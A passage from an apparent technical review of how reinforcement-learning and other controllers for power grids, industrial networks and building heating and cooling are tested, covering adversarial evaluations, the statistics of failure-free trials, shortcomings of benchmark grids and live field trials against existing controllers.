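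The method uses optimisation to find the attack that does the most harm before the batteries respond. That attack may not be the most harmful one when the controller is defending the grid. An attacker who knew the controller might, for example, wait until a particular battery was nearly empty.

The controller is compared with other methods mainly on speed. It took 0.21 milliseconds per decision, while direct optimisation took 817 times as long and model predictive control 14,805 times. If these are ratios of running time, the alternatives needed about 0.17 seconds and 3 seconds. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues argue that emergencies need a response in less than a second, which would rule out their version of predictive control but not direct optimisation. The learned controller's results also cost about 5% more than those of direct optimisation on the smaller system and 2% more on the larger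 one, so an operator who can wait a fifth of a second might prefer direct optimisation.

### Intruders in an industrial network

Controllers that defend a computer network have less information. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) simulates an intruder who tries to disrupt two water tanks in an industrial plant. The defending program receives only counts of network traffic, which also vary in normal operation. Every 30 seconds it can wait, reset one computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything. It loses 10 points for each step with a disrupted tank. It also loses points for resets, so a program that resets constantly scores poorly.

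Le and Stadler's best design first estimates how far the intruder has got, then uses a neural network trained with PPO to choose an action. They trained it in a simulator and tested it on an emulated copy of the plant's network. It faced three attacker strategies for 20 episodes each: one heads straight for the tanks, one explores first, and one avoids components that the defender has recently reset. Its costs were close to those of a defender that could see everything the intruder did.

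A simple threshold rule resets a component when the estimated penalty for leaving it alone exceeds a limit derived from the penalty for a reset. The learned defender beat this rule in the simulator, but the results from the emulated network don't include the rule. The learned defender did worse on the emulated network, as Le and Stadler expected, because the simulator simplifies the network. The rule's performance might have dropped less, since it wasn't trained on the simulator's errors, so the comparison is most needed in this more realistic test.

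Le and Stadler tested the defender against the same three attackers it had trained against. The third is called adaptive, but it follows one fixed strategy and does not learn from the defender's behavior. Le and Stadler say they did not study how well the results carry over to other attacks or plants. They also left out safety limits on the defender's actions, which an operator would need before letting a program restart industrial equipment.

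### An attacker that trains again after the defence changes

In *ROAM*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) built a defence against false sensor readings and put it through a harder test. The system keeps changing the identity labels of a grid's sensors, so a false reading meant for one sensor tends to land on another, where a consistency check is more likely to catch it. A learned controller decides how many sensors to relabel, which ones, and how the control centre recovers their true identities.

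Haider and colleagues first tested the defender on 500 attack scenarios kept out of training. They then trained an attacker that could see the defender's latest settings, trained the defender further against that attacker, and trained the attacker again against the improved defender. Pan and colleagues did not run this last round. The table shows the results for Haider and colleagues' main defender, which uses DQN. An attack counts as stealthy if it reaches its intended sensor and escapes detection. The error is the deviation in the recovered readings at the sensors under attack.

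| Test grid | Stealthy attacks, held-out scenarios | Stealthy attacks, trained attacker | Error, held-out scenarios | Error, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.2% | 2.6% | 15% | 38% |
| 57 buses | 2.9% | 1.8% | 32% | 58% |
| 118 buses | 1.7% | 1.1% | 5% | 21% |

The defence held up well on the main measure, the share of stealthy attacks, and even improved on the two larger grids. But the error in the readings rose on all three grids, and an operator who acts on those readings could make bad decisions. Haider and colleagues report an increase of up to 2.6 times, although their figures for the 118-bus grid show a rise of about four times. The attacker's reward put the most weight on this error, so the attacker found a way to do damage that the main measure hardly reflects.

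The attacker was probably weaker than it could have been, since its first round of training lasted 10,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for the defender's original training. Fixed settings also did well in a separate test on the 14-bus grid. Relabelling every sensor, with a fixed method of recovery, left 1.3% of attacks stealthy, compared with 2.2% for the learned defender and 31% when the system relabelled no sensors. Relabelling more sensors has drawbacks, though. The study didn't test the fixed settings against the trained attacker, so it doesn't show whether learning made the defence harder to exploit.

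*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) compares five learned defenders with a strong simple baseline. A virtual power plant is a group of small generators and batteries that one company runs together. The defender makes small secret changes to their output and checks whether the voltage changes as expected. If it doesn't, something may be interfering with the readings or the commands. The learned defenders choose the size of these changes. The baseline makes random changes within the same limits and uses the same detector.

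The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a defender identifies each of three attack types without confusing them. On a small 13-bus network, the random baseline scored 0.61 to 0.67 in three tests and beat two to four of the five learned defenders. The best learned defender scored 0.65 to 0.71, but scores varied so much over ten runs that its lead could easily be due to chance. Its lead was much clearer on a 123-bus network, at about 0.7 against 0.5, which may be because the right places and sizes for the changes are harder to find with 62 devices than with seven.

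Two of the three tests also changed the network's layout after training, a useful check that few of the other studies include. The "adaptive" attacker is weaker than its name implies, because its typical behaviour shifts from episode to episode but it does not learn to cancel the defender's secret signal. Algikar and colleagues leave an attacker that does learn this to future work, although it would be the most important test of a defence built on a secret signal.

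### What a test without failures can show

Some of these studies report no failures at all, and a simple calculation shows how much that proves. Suppose a controller fails in a share p of all trials and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

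For more than a few dozen trials, this is very close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

Pan and colleagues' retrained controller completed all ten scenarios when there were no attacks, but that result is still compatible with a blackout in a quarter of all three-day periods. Even if Le and Stadler's defender had protected the tanks perfectly in all 20 episodes against one attacker, its failure rate against that attacker could be as high as 14%. For the battery controller, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.06% if there were 5,000 scenarios and 0.6% if there were 500.

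The significance of a 0.06% limit depends on what counts as a trial. If each trial were a day under attack, a controller that failed at this rate would have about a 20% chance of failing at least once in a year of such days. To show that it fails on fewer than one day in ten years, researchers would need about 11,000 days without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. The battery controller's simulations ran over 24-hour periods. If the 5,000 scenarios were hourly states from such periods, they would cover only about 208 days. Conditions are similar from hour to hour within a day, so a controller that copes with one hour will probably cope with the next. In the extreme case, each day counts as a single trial and the limit rises from 0.06% to 1.4%.

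More trials cannot remove the other restriction, which is that the limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. The failure rate p is an average over those attacks. If the test picks attack a with probability q(a), and the controller then fails with probability f(a), the average is

p = Σ q(a) × f(a)

Testing against a random opponent estimates this average, but an attacker who knows the controller's weaknesses can choose the attack with the highest f(a) every time. The average can be low even when f(a) is very high for one attack, as long as the test rarely picks that attack. After 5,000 trials without a failure, any attack that the test picks less than 0.06% of the time could still cause a blackout whenever someone uses it.

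The competition's attack set is large enough for this to matter. If the opponent picked evenly among the 2,880 possible attacks on a day, each would have a 0.035% chance of being chosen. A test of 5,000 random days would miss any particular attack about 18% of the time. For a single known day, researchers could run all 2,880 attacks instead. They would have to repeat this for other days, because a line that is safe to lose in spring may not be safe to lose on a winter evening.

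No similar formula gives a failure rate against an attacker who adapts. Haider and colleagues ran 50 episodes against their trained attacker, but all 50 used the same attacker, so they are weak evidence of what a different one would find. Researchers can search for weaknesses more convincingly by training several adversaries at length from different seeds against the finished controller and reporting the most damaging one. If all of them fail, an operator has more reason to trust the controller but still can't express its risk as a percentage.

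## What standard test grids leave out, and how controllers fail on them

An adversary can find only the weaknesses that the simulator contains. Most of the grid results so far come from three simulated networks, with 14, 36 and 118 substations, and all three differ from a real grid in ways that can change which strategy performs best.

### Where the test grids came from

The IEEE 14-bus and 118-bus grids began as models of parts of the American Electric Power network in the US Midwest as it was in 1962. (A bus is a node of the network, and in these models each one became a substation.) Engineers shared them as test cases for programs that calculate power flows. Testing such a program takes only a single snapshot of demand and generation. The 14-bus data did not include thermal limits, so no line could be counted as overloaded.

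Researchers had to add everything that turns the grid into a control problem. The version for the 2019 L2RPN competition has a nuclear plant, a wind farm, a solar farm and two thermal plants, with time series that imitate French conditions. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020) changed some of the thermal limits to increase the contrast between the high-voltage and low-voltage parts. They found that without any switching, every overload in the first week of all 1,000 scenarios falls on the same line. Raising that line's limit would have removed all of these overloads. A controller that does well on this version may have learned only to relieve one bottleneck, a much narrower skill than running a grid. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) reused the modified limits in *Graph Neural Networks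 for Transmission Grid Topology Control*.

The 36-substation grid is part of the 118-bus grid. For the 2022 competition, the organisers gave the full 118-bus grid the generation mix they expected for 2050, with only 3% fossil fuel. It therefore combines a layout from 1962 with power stations, most of which have not been built.

The 14-substation grid has 20 lines, the 36-substation grid has 59, and the 118-substation grid has 186. Van der Sar and colleagues call the largest "real-size", but Marchesini and colleagues, whose team included staff from several grid operators, say realistic systems have hundreds to thousands of buses. Small grids make the task easier for both greedy search and learned controllers.

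### Which way the simplifications push a comparison

Marchesini and colleagues say the benchmark lacks, among other things, size, real data, exhaustive N-1 checks, realistic consequences of overloads and limits on busbar switching. They also want better models of storage, maintenance and phase-shifting transformers, which steer power between parallel routes. They don't say which strategies each gap favours, but we can reasonably guess in most cases.

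Synthetic demand and weather probably favour learned controllers, because the same program generates the training and test scenarios. Greedy search relies on forecasts, so it probably benefits when those are synthetic too.

Clean measurements favour any strategy that reacts to them over one that does nothing. Real control rooms have to estimate the state of the grid from incomplete and noisy readings. Noise would make greedy search simulate from the wrong starting point and give a learned controller inputs unlike those in its training, but it is less clear which it would hurt more. *FLARE* (2026), a benchmark in which language models restore power to a local network using degraded observations, provides a little evidence. Giving five models the true state changed their average regret, the shortfall from the best available result, by less than 0.05 in either direction. However, a guard program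 blocked more than 15,000 unsafe proposals in these tests, which may have hidden some of the harm from bad readings.

Automatic disconnection, and the rule that one lost load ends the scenario, make the do-nothing baseline look worse than it should. Marchesini and colleagues write that real operators try to prevent overheating at all costs, and operators can also cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. The do-nothing baseline therefore represents a grid with neither a learned controller nor operators. Automatic disconnection can also be lenient. An overload that ends before the line disconnects has no consequences, so a controller that keeps overloading lines for five minutes at a time can still get a perfect survival rate.

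A few simulated blackouts occur only because the power-flow solver fails. De Jong and colleagues removed three scenarios in which the solver failed for reasons unrelated to the controller's actions. A study that kept these scenarios would have counted them as controller failures.

Standard test grids let controllers connect any element to any busbar, which favours greedy search and learned controllers over methods that adjust generators. Operators of real grids cannot make all of these connections, and including their restrictions would shorten the list of possible actions. Splitting a substation also takes a series of switching operations, but the controller of Subramanian and colleagues picks only the final layout. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, treat the move from one topology to the next as a separate problem, which becomes more important as switching becomes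 more frequent. They note that circuit breakers often withstand tens of thousands of operations. A breaker that withstands 20,000 would last more than five years at ten operations a day, but only about ten weeks at one every five minutes.

The simulator also doesn't model the seconds after a switch. Subramanian and colleagues calculated only the steady flows that follow, so a switch that would make a real grid unstable could still count as safe.

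Random faults leave most N-1 cases untested. In the 2022 version of the 118-bus grid, the opponent could attack only 23 of the 186 lines. Other settings are too harsh to show differences between strategies. According to van der Sar and colleagues, earlier researchers found that losing certain lines made the 14-bus grid almost impossible to run, which may partly explain why every strategy did so badly there against an opponent.

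Teams can also exploit the opponent's rules. In the 2026 AI4RealNet competition on the 118-bus grid, each region had its own opponent. It was due to attack about every 32 hours, but cancelled the attack if any of its target lines was already out of service. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, 2026) therefore kept one target line disconnected in each region when the grid could cope without it. Their controller chooses actions by optimisation and simulation, with no learned decision rule, and completed 189 of 208 scenarios.

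A storm can knock out a line whether or not a nearby one is already down, so on a real grid this tactic would give up spare capacity for no benefit. Krame Kadurha and colleagues explain the tactic and the exact rule it depends on. A learned controller could find the same loophole by trial and error, and its designers might mistake the resulting score for skill.

Standard test grids leave out the human operator. This makes the do-nothing baseline look worse than a real control room, where staff already change the topology by hand, mostly from experience. A learned controller may also look worse than it would as an adviser, because an operator could reject its bad suggestions. Subramanian and colleagues tested their controller with the adviser role in mind. They trained it on a single difficult scenario, ran it 14 to 40 times on each of the 1,000 weeks, and counted a week as a success if at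 least one run completed it. By that standard, the controller succeeded in 965 weeks, while the do-nothing baseline completed 297.

The 965 is less impressive than it sounds, because with an average of 33 attempts per week, a controller that succeeded only one time in ten would still complete about 97% of weeks at least once. If the forecast were perfect, an operator with a good simulator could pick out the successful sequence of actions in advance, but real forecasts are not perfect.

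### What 39,635 failed runs had in common

Most studies report how long a controller survived but little about what ended the run. The most detailed exception, *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024), tested three controllers on the 118-bus grid, using 1,662 week-long scenarios with ten random seeds each. The first did nothing. The second was a learned controller with a 95% activation threshold and rules for reconnecting lines and restoring the original layout. The third added a search for complete topologies when the highest loading was between 85% and 95%.

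The do-nothing baseline failed in 99% of its 16,620 runs, the learned controller in 70% and the version with the search in 69%. In the group's earlier tests, the search lengthened average survival by about a quarter. In these runs it cut the number of failed weeks by only 2%, so longer average survival does not necessarily mean many more completed weeks.

Lehna and colleagues recorded the state of the grid one step before each blackout and summarised it in 13 numbers, such as the highest line loading and the number of disconnected lines. A clustering algorithm then sorted the failures into five groups of similar states:

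| State just before the blackout | Do-nothing | Learned | Learned, with search | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many substations switched | 10% | 61% | 58% | 39% |
| Several lines disconnected | 56% | 12% | 12% | 30% |
| Demand lower than at the start | 26% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| Line flows far above their starting level | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Generation far above its starting level | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

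In the failures with disconnected lines, nearly four lines were out on average and the most heavily loaded remaining line was at 143% of its limit, which suggests a cascade was already under way. In the failures with switched substations, an average of 5.5 substations had changed and the most heavily loaded line was at only 103%, so an alarm based on loading alone would have given little warning. Low demand causes trouble through local imbalances, because total generation always matches total demand.

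The high-generation group exists partly because of how the study measured change. Every scenario starts at night, when some generators produce almost nothing, so their output can rise more than a hundredfold by midday. Half of these runs failed within about half a day.

The learned controller had 85% fewer failures with disconnected lines than the do-nothing baseline (1,360 against 9,225), but more failures with switched substations (7,191 against 1,573). The groups describe what the grid looked like, not why it failed, so this increase doesn't show that switching caused the new failures. The grouping algorithm put 10% of the do-nothing baseline's failures in the switched-substation group, even though that baseline never switches anything. A controller that switches when lines are in danger will usually have switched something before a blackout, whether or not the switch helped. To find the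 cause, researchers would have to rerun the last few hours without the switches.

The records also showed a fault in the test itself. The opponent often attacked the line between substations 21 and 22, and losing that line started a cascade that no switching could stop. These attacks caused 4,057 blackouts, or 10% of all failures. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error. Even perfect switching would have failed in about 8% of runs because of it, and an average survival rate would have counted those failures against the controllers.

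Lehna and colleagues then trained several models to predict failure from the current state of the grid. The best model predicted whether a state would lead to a blackout within 25 minutes with 87% accuracy. It did equally well on data from the competition's validation scenarios, which RTE supplied. When it also had to predict whether the blackout was one, three or five steps away, its accuracy was 82%.

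Half the states in the main data set came shortly before a blackout, a far higher share than an operator would see. If only one dangerous-looking state in a hundred led to a blackout, and the model was right 87% of the time about both kinds, about 94% of its alarms would be false. It also classified 38% of the states five steps before a blackout as safe, partly because a sudden attack can cause a blackout in a grid that looks healthy. Lehna and colleagues suggest using such predictions to decide when a controller should act, which may be a better use. Even an imperfect prediction might work better than a fixed activation threshold.

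### How much performance drops on a changed grid

Real grids change constantly because of maintenance, faults and construction. De Jong and colleagues used the 14-bus grid to test how such changes affect neural networks that learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The networks copied the choices of a greedy search and of a more cautious search that also considers the loss of each line. They included a graph network, which has the grid's connections built into its structure, and a plain network, which receives everything as one long list of numbers. The researchers trained the networks on the full grid and on six versions that each lacked one line, then tested them with one of two other lines missing.

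The plain network's accuracy at picking the search's action fell from 76.6% to 34.7%, and the graph network's from 78.5% to 65.1%. The share of simulated days they completed changed much less:

| Strategy | Familiar outages | New outages |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 46.6% | 54.2% |
| Greedy search | 81.8% | 86.3% |
| Cautious search | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Plain network | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Graph network | 87.8% | 88.0% |
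| Graph network trained on the new outages | not tested | 92.7% |

Because the new outages were easier (even the do-nothing baseline completed 7.6 percentage points more days), the graph network appears to have lost nothing on them. A fairer estimate of its loss is the 4.7-point gap between it and the same design trained on the new outages. The plain network went from 4.5 points ahead of greedy search on familiar outages to 2.6 points behind it on new ones, so a comparison using only familiar outages would have wrongly favored the plain network.

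Simulation recovered much of the loss. When a check cancelled any action predicted to overload a line, the plain network completed 87.9% of days with new outages. The completion rate rose to 93.2% when greedy search also took over after a line exceeded its limit. Both additions need an accurate model of the changed grid, which an operator would usually have for planned maintenance.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, measured a similar drop for reinforcement learning in a different task: deciding which of 54 generators on the 118-bus grid should run, and at what output. They used real demand profiles from Great Britain. Two versions of PPO, one of them trained with penalties for breaking limits, had these rates of line overload:

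| Conditions | PPO | PPO with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 36% | 6% |
| Demand 15% higher | 41% | 9% |
| Line limits 15% lower | 49% | 16% |

The version with penalties was safer in every test, but its overload rate nearly tripled when the line limits fell. It also cost £3.50 million a day under normal conditions, compared with £2.89 million for a simple rule that starts the cheapest generators first. That rule ignores line limits, so the two can't be judged on cost alone.

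Neural networks can fail far more badly when conditions change. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) tested programs that predict the cheapest safe generator settings, again without reinforcement learning. On the 118-bus grid, one network's prediction error rose from 0.7% to 78% in a scenario with increased active power. Only two methods kept violations of the grid's limits low, and both corrected the network's answer with a calculation that used the new limits. This correction lost some of the speed that was the reason for using a network.

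None of these studies tested a learned topology controller on an operator's own model of its grid, so they don't show how large the drop would be there. Van der Sar and colleagues say researchers have yet to explore whether a reinforcement-learning controller can apply what it has learned to an unseen grid configuration. The Dutch operator TenneT has a tool that suggests topologies, GridOptions, but the version de Jong and colleagues describe searches by calculating power flows and covers only eight substations.

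### Scenarios that everyone has already used

Keeping test scenarios out of training guards against overfitting in a single study, but not across a field that uses the same public scenarios for years. Later teams reuse thermal limits, activation thresholds and short lists of actions that earlier teams chose because they worked on those scenarios. A new controller can therefore fit the test scenarios quite well before its training begins.

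Some tests of unseen conditions are also very small. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) reports that its controllers generalise to new situations, based on two held-out scenarios on a grid smaller than the 14-bus one. A controller that succeeds in both scenarios could still have a failure rate as high as 78%.

When a benchmark uses synthetic data, its organisers can easily generate new test cases. *FLARE* created test cases with changed grid layouts, power generation and demand only after the rest of the benchmark was frozen. It found no consistent effect from these changes, but notes that this does not prove the models are robust to other changes.

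### Why researchers still need test grids

Operators cannot let a program learn by causing real blackouts, and privacy limits how much of their data they can publish. A public test grid lets anyone rerun a rival's controller under the same conditions and inspect every failure. Test grids are also becoming much faster to run. Pan and colleagues report that moving the whole PowerZooJax simulation onto a graphics processor cut one training run on the 118-bus grid from three hours to under nine minutes, which makes it easier to run enough seeds for a reliable comparison.

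Failure on a test grid can also be more informative than success. Most of the simplifications make the controller's job easier, so a controller that fails despite exact measurements and free switching is unlikely to do better without them. Some failures are caused by the test itself, however, and a baseline helps to identify them. On RL2Grid's 14-bus task, for example, PPO with an idle rule survived almost the whole month, so the test did not cause DQN's early failures. If every strategy fails after the same line is lost, researchers should check the test before attributing the failures to the controllers.

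## Live trials against the existing controller

Running a learned controller on a physical plant is the only way to find out how much of its lead depends on the simulator. Few research groups have done this with the existing controller as the baseline, and nearly all of those worked on heating and cooling. None of the trials described here put a learned controller in charge of the lines or substations of a live power grid, but grid operators can still learn from them how to run such a comparison and what tends to go wrong.

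### A factory heating network where the result reversed

The Technical University of Darmstadt runs a research factory with an industrial energy system. One of its heating networks has two units that burn gas to produce both heat and electricity, a gas boiler and a heat storage tank. Fixed rules normally control it. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, compare these rules with a controller trained in a simulator with PPO:

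| Measure | Rule, 90 simulated days | Learned, 90 simulated days | Rule, 3 real days | Learned, 3 real days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of the heat-and-power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

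In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18% compared with the existing rule and kept the water closer to its target temperature. On the real plant, it cost about 4% more than the rule, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. It did better only on emissions, which were 1% lower than the rule's, compared with 9% lower in simulation.

The rule had the same shortfall in both settings, so the simulator predicted this measure well for the rule but badly for the learned controller. This is a general risk of training in a simulator, because training favours whatever works there, including actions that work only because the simulator is slightly wrong. The learned controller's efficiency hardly changed, but it fell behind the rule, which did five points better on the plant than in simulation. Some of these shifts may come from different demand and prices in the two periods.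 Simulating the same three days would have separated that effect from the simulator's errors, but the paper does not include such a simulation.

Lademann and colleagues found that the learned controller kept the storage tank in constant use, switched often between charging and discharging it, and never ran the second heat-and-power unit. This steadied the system but took no advantage of changing electricity prices. They suggest that the controller lacked forecasts, that its reward may have given too little weight to delayed savings, and that its discount factor was too low. But all of this was also true in simulation, where the controller won, so these explanations fit the missed savings in both settings better than they explain why it lost in the live trial.

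They point to the simulator to explain the reversal itself. They had calibrated it with plant data, and in a two-day check its energy totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated values were at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests errors in the model or the measurements. The tank's state is also hard to measure, because hot and cold water form layers and the tank has only three temperature sensors. Errors in modelling the tank probably do more harm to a controller that constantly charges and empties it than to a rule that uses it less.

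Three days of testing can show very little about costs. The researchers gave both controllers the same heat demand, electricity demand and operating mode, which removes much of the noise, but they could not make the plant start from the same temperatures. A tank that starts warm supplies some heat that the operator does not have to pay for. This might matter over three days, though it would hardly matter over 90, and dividing costs by the energy supplied may not fully correct for it.

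If daily costs still varied by 5% and the days were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two three-day averages would extend about 11 percentage points either way. A 4% loss could easily be chance, but the interval would still exclude the 18% saving from the simulation. The trial is therefore better evidence that the predicted saving failed to appear than that the learned controller is more expensive.

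The plant's rules also served as a fallback. In production mode, they replaced the learned controller whenever the temperature in the middle of a second tank, used as a buffer, was outside the range of 45 to 85 °C. Lademann and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so the learned controller's results may include some hours when the rules were in control. The group has also run model predictive control and a market-based controller on the same network, and its data are public (Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026), *Supplementary Material*).

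### Two cooling plants that changed controllers every day

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is an older study but has the strongest design. It describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane at two cooling plants, one for several buildings on a university campus and the other for a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At both sites, the existing controller was a set of rules that switched equipment on and off and chose settings such as water temperatures and pump flows.

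The learned controller made a decision every five minutes:

1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfied 59 fixed constraints.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes for each combination. They also predicted 24 measurements that had to stay within limits, such as water temperatures.
3. The controller discarded combinations that might break one of those limits. For an upper limit u, it required μ + σ ≤ u, where μ is the average prediction of the ten networks and σ is their standard deviation. The more the networks disagreed, the larger the safety margin.
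4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of decisions it tried a promising but uncertain combination in order to learn from it.

The controller resembled greedy search with a learned model in place of a simulator. It looked only 15 minutes ahead, and a hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run because that choice has longer-lasting effects. The savings therefore provide evidence that learned predictions can improve control, but little evidence about long-term planning.

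Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the plants, so their controller had to learn from plant data. The existing controller's records covered less than a year, and many settings never changed in that time. When networks were trained on those records, their outputs often did not depend on the settings at all. The team eventually trained only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much from the existing controller.

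The two controllers alternated daily, which gave them similar weather. Strict alternation also gives each controller every day of the week once a fortnight, because a week has an odd number of days. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover so that the state left by one controller would not affect the other's results. It then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

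Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the existing controller's rules beforehand, which makes the result more convincing than savings over a poorly tuned controller.

The averaging method could still affect the reported saving. In an invented example, a plant runs for 100 mild hours at 200 kW and 100 hot hours at 800 kW, and a new controller saves 20% in the mild hours and 2% in the hot ones. The average weighted by time is 11%, but the plant saves only 5.6% of its energy because it uses most of that energy in the hot hours. Luo and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts. This matters because their controller did best in cool weather at low load, and less well when the equipment was close to its maximum capacity.

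The season matters for the same reason. Both trials took place between the warmer and cooler parts of the year. Luo and colleagues took the varied weather as a sign that the controller would also work in other seasons. It may, but a trial in a hot summer would probably have found a smaller percentage saving.

At the site with results reported over time, the cumulative saving grew during the trial. The controller may have learned from more data, but the team also fixed software during the trial, and autumn weather left more room for savings. The trial therefore measured a changing controller supported by engineers, and an operator who bought the software without that support might save less.

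Some of the savings may not have required learning. The existing controller kept water returning from the cooling towers at a constant temperature. The learned controller often chose a lower temperature, which increased the towers' energy use but saved more energy in the chillers. It also compensated for faulty sensors. When a chiller's sensor read 2 °F too high compared with the main supply sensor, the learned controller set 47 °F to get 45 °F water. Recalibrating the sensor would have given the existing controller the same benefit, and a better rule for the cooling towers might have achieved part of the remaining savings.

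Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If daily energy use varied by 15% after adjusting for weather and load, 45 days per controller would give an interval of about plus or minus 6 percentage points. Both savings would then be clearly above zero, but the data could not show that the controller worked better at one site than at the other.

### Constraints and the way back to the incumbent

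The reinforcement-learning controller could always obey the 59 constraints on its settings by leaving out forbidden combinations. It could only predict whether a measurement such as a water temperature would stay within its limit an hour or even a few minutes later, so it sometimes broke one of the 24 measurement limits. In one trial, this happened about as often as with the existing controller.

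Writing down the constraints took a lot of work because building managers could recognise a bad situation when they saw one but had never had to list them all in advance. Some constraints contradicted each other and left the RL controller with no permitted action. Others prohibited useful actions that the existing controller was taking. The team found these by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then relaxed the constraints with Trane's help.

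The existing controller ran each plant by default, and the learned controller took over only when an operator turned a switch. The building's management system checked the learned controller's commands and could change them. Control returned automatically to the existing controller if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not find a permitted action. The research team and Trane could also switch the learned controller off whenever they disliked its recommendations, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

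These precautions make a trial much safer, but they complicate the comparison. Suppose the learned controller gets into difficulty at noon and the incumbent takes over. If the analysis counts only the morning, the learned controller's results leave out the difficult hours. A stricter analysis would attribute the whole day's results to the controller that started it. Luo and colleagues don't report how many times control went back to the incumbent or how they treated the hours that followed.

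### A house heated by two advanced controllers

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues tested a learned controller and a predictive controller for about a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Both adjusted a heat pump's thermostat every hour, using the same simple type of thermal model. The predictive controller kept its model fixed, while the learned controller started by imitating the existing control system and then updated its model and priorities every night. The baseline was the heat pump's own control system, which followed the occupants' thermostat settings.

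Daily heating energy E depends heavily on the weather, so the researchers fitted a line for each controller:

E = β(x − x₀)

Here x is the day's average outdoor temperature, x₀ is roughly the temperature at which heating stops, and β is the change in energy use per degree. All three lines share the same x₀, so the saving is 1 − β(new) ÷ β(baseline), whatever the weather. β was −5.25 kWh per degree for the baseline and −4.14 for the learned controller, a saving of about 21%.

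A controller can also save energy by letting the house get colder. To remove this effect, Mulayim and colleagues repeated the calculation with the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature as x. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Predictive controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
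| Saving, adjusted for the indoor-outdoor difference | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature (baseline: 19.9 °C) | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied (baseline: 7.3%) | 9.9% | 13.5% |

More than half of the learned controller's headline saving seems to have come from the house being colder. The occupants reported discomfort three times during the month it ran, first on the second day. The other two times, the house was at 18 °C, exactly the temperature they had requested for that time, so their settings did not fully reflect what they found comfortable.

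The data cannot show which of the two advanced controllers saved more. With the outdoor-temperature adjustment, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 25 points in favour of the learned controller to 20 points in favour of the predictive one. The learned controller has a clearer advantage in labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing it in another house would take about six working days, compared with nine for the predictive controller.

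The evidence for predictive control is also stronger because of when the tests took place. Predictive control alternated with the baseline during the winter of 2022–23, while the learned controller ran two years later, in January and February 2025. Weather adjustment cannot correct for any changes in the house, the heat pump or the occupants' habits over those two years.

By the end of the month, the learned model also wrongly implied that sunshine cools the house. The researchers suspect this happened because its data had too little variety and the heat pump often used a different amount of power than the controller had planned. The controller saved energy anyway, but most of its settings were still changing when the test ended, so the month's average is weak evidence of how it would behave in the following month.

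Even this trial was long for its field. Mulayim and colleagues count only 43 days of earlier tests in homes, across four studies. One of those studies compared a real house under a learned controller with a simulated baseline, so an error in the simulator could have looked like a saving. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) ran a learned controller in a real building for one week.

### An office room with 68% fewer temperature violations

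Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, tested their controller in a single 23 m² office in Switzerland. Pipes in the ceiling carried cold water, and every five minutes the controller chose how far to open the valve. The target was 22 to 24 °C during working hours. The researchers compared three rules in simulation and used the best one, which cooled the room before people arrived, as the baseline for the live trial.

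The learned controllers reduced temperature violations by 68% compared with the rule, without using more energy on average. A violation is the number of degrees outside the target range, added up over the day. The rule was a better baseline than the building's original rule because the researchers had tuned its early-morning cooling in simulation. The timing of the comparison was much weaker, because the rule ran for six days in late June 2023 and the learned controllers ran from July to late August.

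The researchers adjusted each day's violations for the weather by multiplying them by

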